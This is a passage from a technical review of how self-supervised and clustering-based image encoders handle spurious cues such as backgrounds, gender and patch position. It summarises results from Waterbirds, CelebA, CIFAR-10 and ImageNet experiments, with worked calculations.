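Up to a common scale, the encoder places the groups at ±√0.80 = ±0.89 along a background axis and ±√0.52 = ±0.72 along a bird axis. The background separates the images more widely, even though all groups are the same size, because the augmentations change the apparent bird more often than the apparent background.

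Hamidieh and colleagues conclude that a max-margin classifier on this representation will rely on the background. Their paper swaps the symbols for the two middle weights between its definition and its model, so it is safer to work with numbers than with its formulas. The conclusion does not follow if the representation keeps both axes and the classifier's training data contain all four groups. Any weight on the background would then reduce the margin of two groups, so the max-margin classifier ignores the background and classifies every image correctly using the bird axis.

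The background does harm only if something else also goes wrong. If the encoder has room for only one axis besides the constant one, it keeps the background, and the two kinds of bird become indistinguishable. Noise affects the bird axis more because it is narrower. With a standard deviation of 0.5 on each axis, a cut at zero correctly identifies 96% of backgrounds but only 93% of birds. This noise lowers bird accuracy equally in all groups, so it does not produce a gap between the average and the worst group.

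The probe's training data can cause such a gap. Suppose they contain only waterbirds on water and landbirds on land. The max-margin classifier then uses both axes, and the bird contributes 0.52/1.32 = 0.39 of the margin while the background contributes 0.80/1.32 = 0.61. A waterbird on land scores (0.52 − 0.80)/1.32 = −0.21, so it is misclassified. If the augmentations had linked images more strongly by bird than by background, the bird would have contributed more and the classifier would have got these exceptions right.

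Hamidieh and colleagues estimated the real links between groups by training classifiers to tell two groups apart and testing them on augmented images. On Waterbirds, the error was 25.3% for groups with the same background and 11.2% for groups with the same type of bird. The order was the same on the three other datasets they measured. These figures overstate the effect of the augmentations because they include mistakes that the classifiers would also make on unaltered images, and birds are probably harder to tell apart than backgrounds even in those images.

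### Five biased datasets

To see how much this matters in practice, Hamidieh and colleagues trained encoders from scratch with SimSiam, which, like BYOL, does not push other images away. They fitted the probes to data with equal group sizes and compared the results with encoders trained on labels:

| Dataset and spurious cue | SimSiam, average | SimSiam, worst group | Labels, average | Labels, worst group |
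|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, gender | 81.9% | 77.5% | 91.9% | 81.7% |
| Handwritten digits, colour | 82.1% | 80.7% | 98.4% | 94.9% |
| MetaShift cats and dogs, indoors or outdoors | 55.8% | 42.3% | 89.8% | 83.5% |
| CIFAR-10, coloured lines | 75.1% | 43.4% | 89.9% | 79.6% |
| Waterbirds, background | 50.7% | 48.3% | 67.9% | 41.1% |

Without labels, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy was wider on MetaShift and CIFAR-10 and narrower on the other three datasets. On CIFAR-10 it was 32 points, compared with 10 with labels. We can conclude little from the Waterbirds result, because an average of 50.7% is no better than guessing between two kinds of bird. The training set has fewer than 5,000 images, probably too few to learn about birds without labels. A SimSiam encoder trained on ImageNet reached 79.3% on the worst group, while an encoder trained with ImageNet's labels reached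 84.3%.

The researchers also left out SimSiam's colour changes. This may have worsened the results for the coloured digits and lines, because those changes would have weakened the spurious cue.

Equalising the groups during self-supervised training, either by repeating images from rare groups or by dropping images from common ones, did not reliably help. This agrees with the eigenvalues above, which favour the background even when the groups are the same size. Another likely reason is that the encoder learned less overall. On CIFAR-10 with coloured lines, repeating rare images lowered average accuracy from 75.0% to 57.4%.

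Their own method, LateTVG, makes a copy of the encoder and sets the smallest weights in its last layers to zero. The encoder processes one view of an image, the copy processes the other, and training pulls the two representations together. The researchers expected this pruning to affect rare groups most, which would raise their loss and give them more influence. The table shows worst-group accuracy, with an average over the five best pruning settings for LateTVG:

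| Dataset | SimSiam | Rare groups repeated | LateTVG |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 77.5% | 81.6% | 81.8% |
| Handwritten digits | 80.7% | 75.4% | 77.2% |
| MetaShift | 42.3% | 45.1% | 60.3% |
| CIFAR-10 with lines | 43.4% | 24.1% | 54.6% |
| Waterbirds | 48.3% | 48.0% | 51.9% |

LateTVG helped on four of the five datasets, although part of the gain may come from picking the best settings. The paper's headline figures are higher, including a worst-group accuracy of 79.6% on MetaShift. But the paper reports an average accuracy of only 70.1% for the same method. A model's worst-group accuracy can't exceed its average accuracy, so the two numbers must come from different models.

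It is also unclear whether LateTVG makes encoders rely less on backgrounds. The researchers greyed out the objects in photographs from 15 ImageNet categories, so that a probe could use only the surroundings to classify them. With one pruning setting, LateTVG lowered accuracy on these images from 61.6% to 59.5%, but accuracy on the intact photographs fell by almost as much, from 79.5% to 78.0%.

### Sampling the images an encoder learns slowly

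Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Making Self-supervised Learning Robust to Spurious Correlation via Learning-speed Aware Sampling*, look for exceptions during training. They noticed that an encoder takes longer to match the two views of an image when the image goes against a spurious correlation. Their method tracks the similarity s between the two views of each training image and draws the image with a probability proportional to

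max(0, s* − γ(s − s*))

where s* is a low percentile of all the similarities and γ sets how strongly speed matters. If s* is 0.6 and γ is 2, an image with s = 0.5 gets a weight of 0.8 and one with s = 0.8 gets 0.2, so training uses the slow image four times as often. As with Just Train Twice, some of the images it favours are probably just blurred or cluttered.

The main test used a version of CIFAR-10 in which each class of object usually has its own type of image corruption, such as a particular kind of noise. In the test images, the corruption is random. When 95% of training images had the usual corruption for their class, the new sampling raised SimCLR's accuracy from 44.1% to 48.0%. When 99.5% did, accuracy rose from 23.0% to 24.2%. Other self-supervised methods improved by similar amounts, but the choice of method affected accuracy more than the sampling did. Without the new sampling,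 SimSiam reached 21.2% on the 95% version and DINO reached 52.8%.

On CelebA, Zhu and colleagues fitted the probe to the biased training set. It recognised 37.2% of blond men with ordinary SimCLR and 38.9% with the new sampling. Hamidieh and colleagues fitted their probe to balanced groups, and their SimCLR encoder reached 76.7% on its worst group. The studies differ in other ways, but the probe's training data probably explain most of the gap in results, as in the calculation with the bird and background axes.

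Park, Jung and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Supervised Debiasing Using Low Rank Regularization*, deliberately bias an encoder by training it to make the numbers in its representation repeat one another, which leaves room for little besides the spurious cue. They then give extra weight to the images that a classifier on this encoder gets wrong. In a version trained with labels on the damaged CIFAR-10 images, the biased model misclassified 51.4% of the exceptions to the spurious pattern, compared with 0.06% for an ordinary network, which had memorised nearly all of them. The biased encoder can also be trained without labels, but finding its errors still requires class labels.

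### Labels against no labels when the cue is perfect

The clearest evidence in favour of training without labels comes from *How Robust Is Unsupervised Representation Learning to Distribution Shift?* (Shi, Torr and colleagues, 2022), which compared a network trained with labels with three self-supervised methods (SimCLR, SimSiam and BYOL) and four kinds of autoencoder. One test used the first section's images of digits glued to photographs, with planes in place of trucks. After training the encoders, the researchers fitted probes to classify the photographs, using images in which digits and photographs were paired at random.

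The probes were right 51.5% of the time with the encoder trained on labels, which is close to chance. Their accuracy averaged 86.1% with the self-supervised encoders and 79.9% with the autoencoders. A network trained on labels can learn only the digit, because the digit predicts the label perfectly, but the other encoders had to represent more of the image.

When the researchers fitted the probes to the original images, where digit and photograph always matched, all three kinds of encoder scored about 51%. The self-supervised encoders had learned the photographs, but the probes used the digits. Gaining this kind of advantage therefore requires some data without the spurious correlation.

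In a second test, which used simple figures, colour always matched shape. With an unbiased probe, shape accuracy was 44.0% for the encoder trained with labels, 82.7% for the self-supervised encoders and 52.5% for the autoencoders. When the correlation between colour and shape was weaker, the supervised and self-supervised encoders did about equally well.

Shi and colleagues attribute Robinson and colleagues' opposite conclusion about contrastive learning to biased probes. That explanation does not fit the results on the artificial images with 10 colours, shapes and textures, because every combination was equally common and the probes had no correlation to exploit. A better explanation may be that the results depend on how well the easy cue identifies an individual image. A colour that indicates one of three shapes cannot distinguish one image from hundreds of others, so learning other features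 still lowers the contrastive loss. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the random numbers were almost enough to identify an image.

On real images the differences were smaller. Shi and colleagues used tissue scans from several hospitals and satellite photographs from several continents, again with probes fitted to a little data from the new setting. The last two rows show versions in which they chose the training images so that the place always matched the label:

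| Test | Labels | Self-supervised | Autoencoders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tissue scans, average | 86.8% | 89.8% | 86.9% |
| Satellite images, worst region | 35.6% | 29.6% | 22.8% |
| Tissue scans, perfect correlation | 73.4% | 80.9% | 83.1% |
| Satellite images, perfect correlation, worst region | 25.7% | 26.9% | 18.3% |

With a perfect correlation, the self-supervised encoders moved ahead on the satellite images by only about one point. Their average on the tissue scans covers a wide range, from 74.8% for BYOL to 85.8% for SimCLR.

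Shi and colleagues also stress that labelled encoders lose more accuracy when the setting changes. On the original satellite images, the labelled encoder lost 37.7 points and the self-supervised ones lost 9.1. But the labelled encoder started at 73.3%, compared with 38.7% for the self-supervised ones, and was still more accurate after the change. The self-supervised encoders lost less accuracy mostly because they had learned so little about the familiar images.

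A difference in training data helps reconcile these results with those of Hamidieh and colleagues. All five of their training sets included some exceptions, so training with labels rewarded learning the core feature, and the encoders trained with labels had better worst-group accuracy on every dataset except Waterbirds. Self-supervised encoders had their large advantage in Shi and colleagues' artificial tests, where the training data contained no exceptions.

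## Self-labelling by clustering: what decides the clusters

Chen and colleagues expected clustering methods to suppress features in the same way as contrastive methods, but they did not test any clustering methods. The clusters serve as training labels, so what a network learns depends heavily on which cue decides the clusters.

### DeepCluster

Caron, Bojanowski and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, introduced DeepCluster, which learns from ImageNet's photographs without their labels. It repeats four steps:

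1. Compute the representation of the centre of every image.
2. Reduce each representation to 256 numbers, whiten them, and scale the result to length 1.
3. Sort the images into clusters with k-means, the algorithm used earlier to group images from web collections.
4. Train the network for one pass through the data to predict each image's cluster from randomly cropped and mirrored versions of it.

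The first clusters come from a network with random weights. Even that network's representations contain some information, because images with similar edges and textures give similar outputs. A classifier fitted to these representations gets 12% of ImageNet images right, compared with 0.1% for guessing. DeepCluster builds on this weak signal. Its clusters increasingly matched ImageNet's categories during training, although the method never used those categories.

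DeepCluster has two safeguards against collapse, in which every image ends up in one cluster. When a cluster becomes empty, the algorithm splits another in two, and during training it samples images so that every cluster counts equally. K-means, the clustering algorithm it uses, also tends to produce fairly even clusters. The researchers tried a different algorithm that produced very uneven clusters, with fewer than 10 images in almost a third of them and about 3,000 in the largest. The results were similar, so the clusters don't need to be even as long as training gives each one equal weight.

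DeepCluster also guards against colour, a likely shortcut, by applying a Sobel filter to each image before the network processes it. The filter discards colour and emphasises edges. Without it, most first-layer detectors responded only to colour. Removing the filter also lowered linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet from 38.2% to 30.6% at the fifth layer, but only from 41.0% to 39.2% at the third. The fifth layer is closer to the pseudo-labels, so the larger drop there may mean that colour had influenced the clusters. Even with the filter, some detectors in later layers responded to blurred backgrounds, or to drawings rather than photographs.

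### SeLa and the equal-size constraint

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *Self-Labelling via Simultaneous Clustering and Representation Learning*, pointed out that DeepCluster's two steps do not minimise the same quantity. Their method, SeLa, uses the ordinary classification loss for both:

E = −(1/N) Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here N is the number of images and p(yᵢ | xᵢ) is the probability the network assigns to label yᵢ for image xᵢ. Training with human labels changes only the network. SeLa also changes the labels, so without a further condition it could reach zero loss by giving every image the same label.

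SeLa rules this out with the equal-size constraint, which requires each of the K labels to go to exactly N/K of the N images. Asano and colleagues show that the constraint also follows from the more general aim of maximizing the information a label carries about which image it belongs to. That information is greatest when all labels are equally common and the network is certain of each image's label.

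Finding the best labels under this constraint is an optimal transport problem, like planning the cheapest deliveries from warehouses with fixed stocks to shops with fixed orders. Exact methods are too slow for a million images, so SeLa uses the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm:

1. Put the network's probabilities in a table with a row for each label and a column for each image, and raise every entry to a power λ.
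2. Multiply each row by a number that makes it add up to N/K.
3. Multiply each column by a number that makes it add up to 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both conditions hold.

For example, suppose there are four images and two labels, A and B, and the network considers A more likely for every image. The next table follows the row for label A:

| | Image 1 | Image 2 | Image 3 | Image 4 | Total |
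|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's probability of A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 3.00 |
| After scaling the rows, λ = 1 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.40 | 2.00 |
| After scaling the columns | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 2.09 |
| Final values, λ = 1 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 2.00 |
| Final values, λ = 10 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 2.00 |

Images 3 and 4 end up with label B, although the network gave A a higher probability for both. An image's pseudo-label thus depends on how that image compares with the others. A larger λ brings the values closer to 0 or 1. On ImageNet, the algorithm finishes within two minutes.

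### From SeLa to SwAV and DINO

DeepCluster and SeLa must process the whole dataset before assigning new labels. *Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features by Contrasting Cluster Assignments* (Caron, Misra and colleagues, 2020) presents SwAV, which assigns labels within each batch. It compares the representations of two views of an image with a set of learned vectors called prototypes, one for each cluster. Three rounds of Sinkhorn-Knopp spread the batch evenly over the prototypes. The network then learns to predict each view's cluster assignment from the other view. SwAV keeps the assignments fractional because rounding them to 0 or 1 gave worse results with small batches.

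A linear probe on SwAV reached 75.3% on ImageNet, compared with 61.5% for SeLa and 76.5% for a network trained with labels. Part of SwAV's improvement came from multi-crop, which adds several small crops of each image and trains the network to predict the cluster of a large view from a small one. This might encourage the network to rely on backgrounds, because if the clusters follow the background, a small crop that shows only water is enough to predict the cluster.

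DINO makes the preference for equal clusters less strict. Two copies of a network, a student and a teacher, each assign an image probabilities over many unnamed categories. The student learns to match the teacher's output for a different view of the image, and the teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. According to *Emerging Properties in Self-Supervised Vision Transformers* (2021), which introduced DINO, two operations on the teacher's output together prevent collapse. Centring subtracts the average output so that no category dominates, and sharpening concentrates the probabilities on fewer categories. DINO collapsed when *The Common Stability Mechanism behind most Self-Supervised Learning Approaches* (2024) tested it without centring on 100 ImageNet categories.

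Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026), in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*, connect centring to equal-size clusters. They add a preference for equal-size clusters to the training objective and derive the rule that the teacher should divide each cluster's probability by its average. In the table above, the average probability is 0.75 for label A and 0.25 for label B. For image 4, the rule gives 0.60/0.75 = 0.80 for A and 0.40/0.25 = 1.60 for B. After rescaling, these become 0.33 and 0.67, the same values as after the first round of Sinkhorn-Knopp. Centring does nearly the same thing, but it averages the logarithms of the probabilities instead of the probabilities.

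*Spectral Ghost in Representation Learning* (Dai, Li and Schuurmans, 2026) also groups DeepCluster, SeLa, SwAV and DINO as methods in which the network learns a hidden category for each image. However, DINO's centring is looser than SeLa's constraint, and DINO's categories can remain unequal in size.

### Two clusters and two cues

Asano and colleagues note that the same images can often be grouped equally well by colour, size, type of object or viewpoint. (When an algorithm clusters patches instead of whole images, it can also group them by position.) An equal-size constraint helps decide between such groupings, because some cues divide the images more evenly than others.

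Suppose that a collection has 80 landbirds and 20 waterbirds, half of each on land and half on water, and that SeLa must form two clusters of 50. Grouping by background produces two clusters of 50, and a network that detects the background can predict them with a loss of zero. Grouping by bird does not fit the constraint, because 30 landbirds have to join the 20 waterbirds. A network that uses only the type of bird cannot predict which landbirds belong in which cluster. Its best prediction for a landbird is 62.5% for one cluster and 37.5% for the other, which gives an average loss of 0.53 over the whole collection, compared with 0.69 for guessing.

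| | Birds 80/20, backgrounds 50/50 | Birds 50/50, backgrounds 80/20 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the clusters follow the bird | 0.53 | 0 |
| Loss if the clusters follow the background | 0 | 0.53 |

If the proportions are reversed, the constraint favours grouping by bird. Without any constraint, both groupings would have zero loss, and so would a single cluster containing every image.

K-means also favours even splits, but more weakly. If a cue divides the images into shares p and 1 − p whose centres are a distance d apart in the representation, splitting by that cue lowers the average squared distance from the cluster centres by p(1 − p)d². The reduction is 0.25d² for an even split and 0.16d² for an 80/20 split. K-means therefore splits the images by the 80/20 cue if its two sides are more than 1.25 times as far apart as those of the even cue. DeepCluster whitens the features, which makes distance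 matter less and how cleanly a cue divides the images matter more.

The group sizes in the standard benchmarks suggest which cue two equal clusters would follow. In Waterbirds, 23% of the training images show waterbirds and 26% have water in the background, so the equal-size constraint favours neither cue much. In CelebA, 42% of the faces belong to men but only 15% have blond hair. The same calculation gives a loss of 0.23 for clusters that follow gender and 0.58 for those that follow hair colour, so equal sizes would favour gender, the spurious cue. This is only a prediction, since a real network could also group the faces by pose, lighting or anything else that divides them evenly.

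### When training on the clusters strengthens a cue

If the first clusters follow the background, the network learns to separate backgrounds more widely, which makes the next round of clustering more likely to follow the background again. The loss rewards information about the bird only if it helps predict the clusters, so the network's reliance on the background can grow from round to round. Pseudo-labels from a classifier trained on human labels can behave differently because they have a different starting point.

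Asano and colleagues showed how much a signal can grow in this way. They started with random labels and fitted linear probes to the fourth layer of AlexNet, an older convolutional network. When they never updated the labels, accuracy on ImageNet was 18.3%, barely above the 16.3% of an untrained network. With 40 updates it rose to 43.4%, and with 80 to 44.7%. They measured how well the network learned object categories, but the same process could strengthen information about backgrounds.

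A bias in the final labels would also spread to other networks trained on them. Asano and colleagues trained a new AlexNet from scratch on SeLa's labels, and it reached 46.5%, almost the same as the original network's 46.7%. A new network could therefore recover nearly everything useful that the first had learned from its labels alone. An AlexNet trained on labels from a ResNet-50 did even better than one trained directly with SeLa.

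Early clusters can still change later in training. Caron and colleagues compared DeepCluster's clusters before and after each pass through the data, using a score that is 1 when two groupings match perfectly. The score rose during training but stayed below 0.8, so many images were still changing clusters at the end.

With more clusters, one simple cue is less likely to be enough to predict an image's cluster. With two equal clusters, a background with two values can reduce the loss from log 2 = 0.69 to zero. With 3,000 equal clusters, guessing gives a loss of log 3,000 = 8.0, and knowing the background reduces it only to log 1,500 = 7.3, so the network has to learn much more to predict the clusters well. SeLa worked best with 3,000 clusters and DeepCluster with 10,000, although ImageNet has only 1,000 categories.

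More clusters also reduce the influence of unequal proportions. With five equal clusters, an 80/20 split between landbirds and waterbirds fits exactly, because landbirds can fill four clusters and waterbirds one. Very small groups need many more clusters. The 56 waterbirds on land in the Waterbirds training set could fill their own cluster only if there were about 86. With fewer, they have to share a cluster with either waterbirds on water or landbirds on land. But having many clusters does not protect against a cue with thousands of values, such as the exact place where a photograph was taken.

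Augmentation limits which cues can define the clusters, because the network has to predict an image's cluster from altered versions of it. If crops preserve the background better than the bird, as Hamidieh and colleagues' estimates for Waterbirds suggest, clusters based on the background would be easier to predict. Instead of relying on augmentation, a researcher who knows the unwanted cue can add a constraint that keeps the clusters from depending on it.

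SeLa can also learn several groupings at once, using a shared encoder and giving each grouping its own final layer and labels. With ten groupings instead of one, linear-probe accuracy rose from 51.8% to 61.5% for ResNet-50 and from 44.7% to 46.7% for AlexNet. The groupings probably captured partly different properties, since ten identical ones would have added little. But the training loss is only the sum of the ten groupings' losses, so it would not prevent them all from following the same dominant cue.

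### A shared preference for equal clusters

Some methods without a visible clustering step may have a similar preference. Assran, Balestriero and colleagues (2022) proved in *The Hidden Uniform Cluster Prior in Self-Supervised Learning* that several self-supervised losses are variants of k-means. The proof covers SwAV and MSN (Masked Siamese Networks), which use prototypes, and VICReg, which pulls two views together while keeping the numbers in the representation varied and uncorrelated. With further assumptions, the result extends to SimCLR.

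For the methods without prototypes, the argument starts from an identity. For a cluster of n images with centre μ,

Σ ‖zᵢ − μ‖² = (1/2n) Σ ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖²

where the sum on the right runs over all ordered pairs in the cluster. A method can therefore minimise the k-means objective by comparing pairs of representations, without computing any centres. The proofs do not give all these methods an equally strong preference for equal sizes. SwAV enforces them, and MSN rewards them through a term in its loss. For VICReg and SimCLR, the conclusion also depends on the observation that k-means itself works best with clusters of similar size.

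To test the consequences, Assran and colleagues changed how ImageNet's images were combined into batches. Normal batches contained images from 960 of the 1,000 categories. Imbalanced batches contained only eight categories for SimCLR and two for MSN and VICReg. Over the whole of training, every image was still equally likely to appear. The table shows how many points each method gained or lost on three tasks because of the imbalanced batches:

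| Method | ImageNet categories | Types of place | Distance to objects in artificial scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | −11.2 | −5.2 | +0.9 |
| MSN | −17.7 | −4.6 | +1.9 |
| VICReg | −17.7 | −6.0 | +0.7 |
| data2vec | −0.8 | 0.0 | −1.5 |
| Masked autoencoder | −0.1 | +0.1 | 0.0 |

The last two methods, whose accuracy hardly changed, have no term that spreads the images of a batch apart. The other methods do, so when a batch has only two categories, they have to spread its images out using differences within a category. Pictures generated from MSN's prototypes support this explanation. After normal training, the prototypes often corresponded to particular kinds of object, but after imbalanced training they corresponded more to shape, pose or texture.

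SimCLR's result has another possible explanation. Robinson and colleagues proved that the best contrastive encoder ignores any feature shared by all the images in a comparison. Images in a batch with few categories share many features. Assran and colleagues did not test DeepCluster, SeLa, SwAV or DINO in this experiment.

A smaller experiment is closer to the example with birds and backgrounds. The researchers pasted a handwritten digit into the corner of grey CIFAR-10 photographs. The ten kinds of object were equally common, but the digits followed a power law, with the most common digit in about 20% of images and the rarest in about 6%. Training encouraged equal clusters in one version of MSN and clusters with the same proportions as the digits in another. To see what each encoder had learned, the researchers looked for the images with the most similar representations. These images had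 different digits in the version with equal clusters, so that encoder had discarded the digit, but they had the same digit in the version with matching proportions.

Here the preference for equal clusters removed an irrelevant cue, but it could also remove a core feature that divides the images unevenly. The evidence is a set of example images, with no accuracy figure. The researchers also do not report results for equally common digits, so the result does not show that the encoder would have kept an evenly distributed digit. And if there were many clusters, common digits could have filled more of them than rare ones, so the two-cluster arithmetic may not fully explain the result.

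### Matching the clusters to the data

Assran and colleagues' remedy, called PMSN, lets the user choose the preferred cluster sizes. MSN's loss has a term that is lowest when the average assignment p̄ is spread evenly over the clusters. PMSN replaces it with

λ D(p̄ ‖ q), where q_k is proportional to 1/k^τ

D measures how far the average assignment is from the chosen proportions q, and λ now sets the weight of this term. With τ = 0, the clusters should be equal in size. With larger values, a few should be much bigger than the rest. For τ = 0.25 and 1,000 clusters, the largest would be 5.6 times as large as the smallest.

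The researchers trained this method on iNaturalist, which has about 430,000 photographs of 8,142 species, some pictured far more often than others. Linear probes on the trained encoders identified the species in 29.1% of images when the method was set to favour clusters of equal size, 30.1% with τ = 0.25, and 32.1% with the true proportions of the species. Results on other tasks mostly improved too. But the true proportions come from human labels, which are normally unavailable in this kind of training.

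On ImageNet, whose categories are roughly equal in size, the power law reduced probe accuracy from 41.9% to 22.0% on iNaturalist species and from 54.0% to 38.3% on types of place. Only the test of distances in artificial scenes improved, by 8 points. The remedy therefore requires some knowledge of the category proportions. Matching the proportions of the labels would not help if the spurious cue had the same proportions, as it nearly does in Waterbirds.

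Asano and colleagues found much less sensitivity to imbalance in SeLa. They removed 10% of the images of one CIFAR-10 class, 20% of the next, and so on. Linear-probe accuracy fell by 2.6 points for SeLa, 2.3 for a version with k-means, and 3.4 for a network trained with labels. The two papers' results probably differ because their tests were so different. SeLa had 128 clusters for ten classes, so even a rare class could fill one or more. SeLa also applies the equal-size constraint to the whole dataset, so the composition of a single batch matters less. SwAV applies the constraint to each batch, which may make it more sensitive.

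These experiments show that encoders can lose information about objects when categories are unequal, but not that clustering amplifies a spurious correlation. Amplification would require a cue that correlates with the label in the training data, and the researchers did not measure worst-group accuracy for any such cue.

### Direct comparisons

Some studies do compare clustering with other kinds of training on images that contain social biases. Sirotkin, Carballeira and Escudero-Viñolo (2022), in *A study on the distribution of social biases in self-supervised learning*, tested 11 self-supervised versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet. They adapted a psychological test of associations, such as whether pictures of thin people are closer to pleasant pictures than those of overweight people are. For each picture t of a person, they computed

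s(t) = average similarity to the pleasant pictures − average similarity to the unpleasant ones

They counted a bias when the difference in s between the two sets of people was too large to be a likely result of chance.

At a threshold of p < 0.01, the 39 association tests found 8 to 12 biases in each contrastive network but only 2 in ODC, a version of DeepCluster that updates its labels after every batch. ODC was slightly more accurate on ImageNet than one of the contrastive networks, so it did not have fewer biases simply because it had learned less. A comparison of five contrastive networks with five others gave p = 0.045.

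This is weak evidence that clustering reduces bias. Only two of the five other networks used clustering. The rest solved puzzles such as predicting an image's rotation, a task that produced no biases at the same threshold. SwAV was left out of the group comparison because it combines both approaches. The networks were also trained differently, with 440 passes through the data for ODC and 200 for the contrastive networks.

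The test itself also has a problem, because it found many biases in networks with random weights. Sirotkin and colleagues retested 13 of these biases after shuffling the pixels of the pictures representing the two groups, which left only their colours and brightness, and 11 remained. The pleasant pictures were brighter on average, as were the pictures of people with light skin, so part of what the test measures may be brightness. *A Multidimensional Analysis of Social Biases in Vision Transformers* (2023) reports that models trained on the same data can show opposite biases, and that the training task, architecture and model size all affect the biases.

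A better-controlled comparison points the other way. Goyal, Duval and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Models Are More Robust And Fair When Pretrained On Uncurated Images*, trained the same architecture on ImageNet twice, once with labels and once with SwAV. They then took images of faces and searched a database for the face with the most similar representation. The table shows how often that face had the same gender as the original:

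| Encoder | Training images | Women | Men | Women with darker skin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | ImageNet | 67.5% | 91.8% | 58.2% |
| SwAV | ImageNet | 62.1% | 93.0% | 50.3% |
| SEER, same architecture | 1 billion from Instagram | 86.7% | 96.1% | 78.2% |
| SEER, 10 billion weights | 1 billion from Instagram | 93.9% | 95.8% | 90.3% |

On the same images, the gap between men and women was 31 points for SwAV and 24 for the network trained with labels. SwAV also did worse on women with darker skin, the group with the worst results. This resembles amplification, but the comparison covers only one pair of networks, and the study did not identify a cue that caused the errors.

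SEER also uses SwAV, so clustering alone cannot explain why its gap was only 9 points. Goyal and colleagues credit the diversity of its training images, but the number of images could also explain the result, as in Li and colleagues' tests of SEER.

Which encoder looks more biased depends on the test, and in another test SwAV did better than the labelled network. After both were trained further on human labels, the labelled network gave faces a harmful non-human label, such as the name of an animal, in 1.8% to 6.0% of images, depending on gender and skin tone, compared with 0.1% to 0.3% for SwAV. SwAV also labelled more of the pictures correctly as faces or people, so its lower rate of harmful labels did not come only from giving fewer labels.

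The crops seem to affect texture bias more than the clusters do. Ryali and colleagues found that the self-supervised methods they tested generally had a higher shape bias than a network trained with labels. SwAV was an exception, which they attribute to multi-crop. Without the small crops, its shape bias was 27.4%.

DeepCluster's results on scenes suggest that clusters may keep more information about surroundings than about objects. A linear probe on the best layer of an AlexNet trained with DeepCluster reached 39.8% accuracy on ImageNet's categories, compared with 50.5% for a network trained on ImageNet's labels. On the scenes in Places, the figures were much closer, at 37.5% and 39.4%. However, the labelled network had an advantage on ImageNet because it had trained on the same categories. Recognising a scene is also different from relying on the background behind an object.

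The closest thing to a test with a planted shortcut is Zhu and colleagues' version of CIFAR-10 with corrupted images, on which DINO did better than SimCLR and SimSiam. But DINO differs from the other two in more than its use of clusters, and the results don't include DeepCluster, SeLa or SwAV.

A non-exhaustive search found no controlled comparison of clustering, contrastive and labelled training on Waterbirds, CelebA or a similar benchmark. CelebA would suit such an experiment because its group sizes give a clear prediction. With two equal clusters, SeLa should be more likely to separate images by gender than by hair colour, and this tendency should weaken as the number of clusters grows.

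## Clusters used to detect or remove a bias

A researcher who knows about an unwanted cue in advance, such as gender in CelebA, can change the clustering to exclude it. This is easiest when the cue is a patch's position in its image, because the position is available without labeling.

### Patches grouped by position

*Cluster and Predict Latent Patches for Improved Masked Image Modeling* (Darcet, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2025) introduced CAPI, a self-supervised method that clusters patches instead of whole images. Like DINO, it has a teacher and a student network. The teacher processes the full image as a grid of 14 × 14 patches, and a clustering step spreads these patches over 16,384 clusters. The student receives only 35% of the patches and learns to predict the clusters of the missing ones.

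During training, the researchers noticed a failure they call positional collapse. The networks receive each patch's position along with its content, and position began to outweigh content. In the extreme case, each cluster corresponds to a position in the image. The student network is given the missing patch's position, so it can predict the cluster perfectly without learning anything about the picture. More often, the clusters mixed position and content.

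Clusters of equal size do not prevent this. Suppose there are only two positions, top and bottom, and two clusters, A and B. The table shows the share of patches in each combination:

| | Clusters follow position | Clusters ignore position |
|---|---|---|
| Top, cluster A | 50% | 25% |
| Top, cluster B | 0% | 25% |
| Bottom, cluster A | 0% | 25% |
| Bottom, cluster B | 50% | 25% |

A and B are the same size in both columns. What differs is the mutual information, which measures how much the position reveals about the cluster:

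I(P; C) = Σ p(position, cluster) log₂ [p(position, cluster) / (p(position) p(cluster))]

In the first column, the two combinations that occur each contribute 0.5 × log₂(0.5/0.25) = 0.5 bits, for a total of 1 bit. In the second column, every ratio is 0.25/(0.5 × 0.5) = 1, and the logarithm of 1 is zero, so the position provides no information.

Darcet and colleagues get the second pattern by running Sinkhorn-Knopp separately on the patches at each position. Every cluster then receives about the same number of patches from each of the 196 positions, so the joint distribution of positions and clusters is nearly uniform and all the ratios are close to 1.

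With this change, Darcet and colleagues no longer saw positional collapse, but accuracy barely improved. The score rose from 28.5 to 29.1 on ADE20K, a test of labelling every part of a scene, and accuracy rose from 81.3% to 81.4% on ImageNet. Differences this small could be due to chance, so the main benefit is more stable training.

Correcting another position bias helped more. The patches hidden from the student were usually near the edges, so it mostly predicted the surroundings from the centre. Shifting the hidden region by a random amount, with wraparound at the edges, raised one score from 27.2 to 29.1 and the other from 80.7% to 81.4%.

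Forcing independence can also distort the clusters. For example, sky is mostly at the top of photographs, so a cluster that must take equally many patches from the top and the bottom cannot contain all the sky and nothing else.

The alternative is to remove position after training. Venkataramanan, Pariza and colleagues (2025), in *Franca*, sorted DINOv2's patch representations into about 65,000 clusters and found that many clusters drew their patches from one fixed place. Their remedy, RASA, fits a linear predictor of each patch's row and column. It turns the predictor's two weight vectors into perpendicular vectors of length 1, u and v, and subtracts the part of the representation z that lies along them:

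z′ = z − (z·u)u − (z·v)v

RASA then fits a new predictor to what is left and repeats the subtraction until the predictions stop improving, usually within nine rounds. The result is a single matrix that can be merged into the encoder's last layer, so it adds no computation later. RASA removes only the position information that a linear predictor can find, so a more complex classifier might still recover the position.

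After RASA, the clusters contained patches from more varied positions in the image. RASA's own effect on accuracy is harder to judge because the main comparison combines it with further training on larger images. Together, the two steps raised the ADE20K score of a mid-sized Franca encoder from 31.6 to 35.0 and that of a matching DINOv2 encoder from 30.0 to 32.4.

### Clusters independent of a recorded cue

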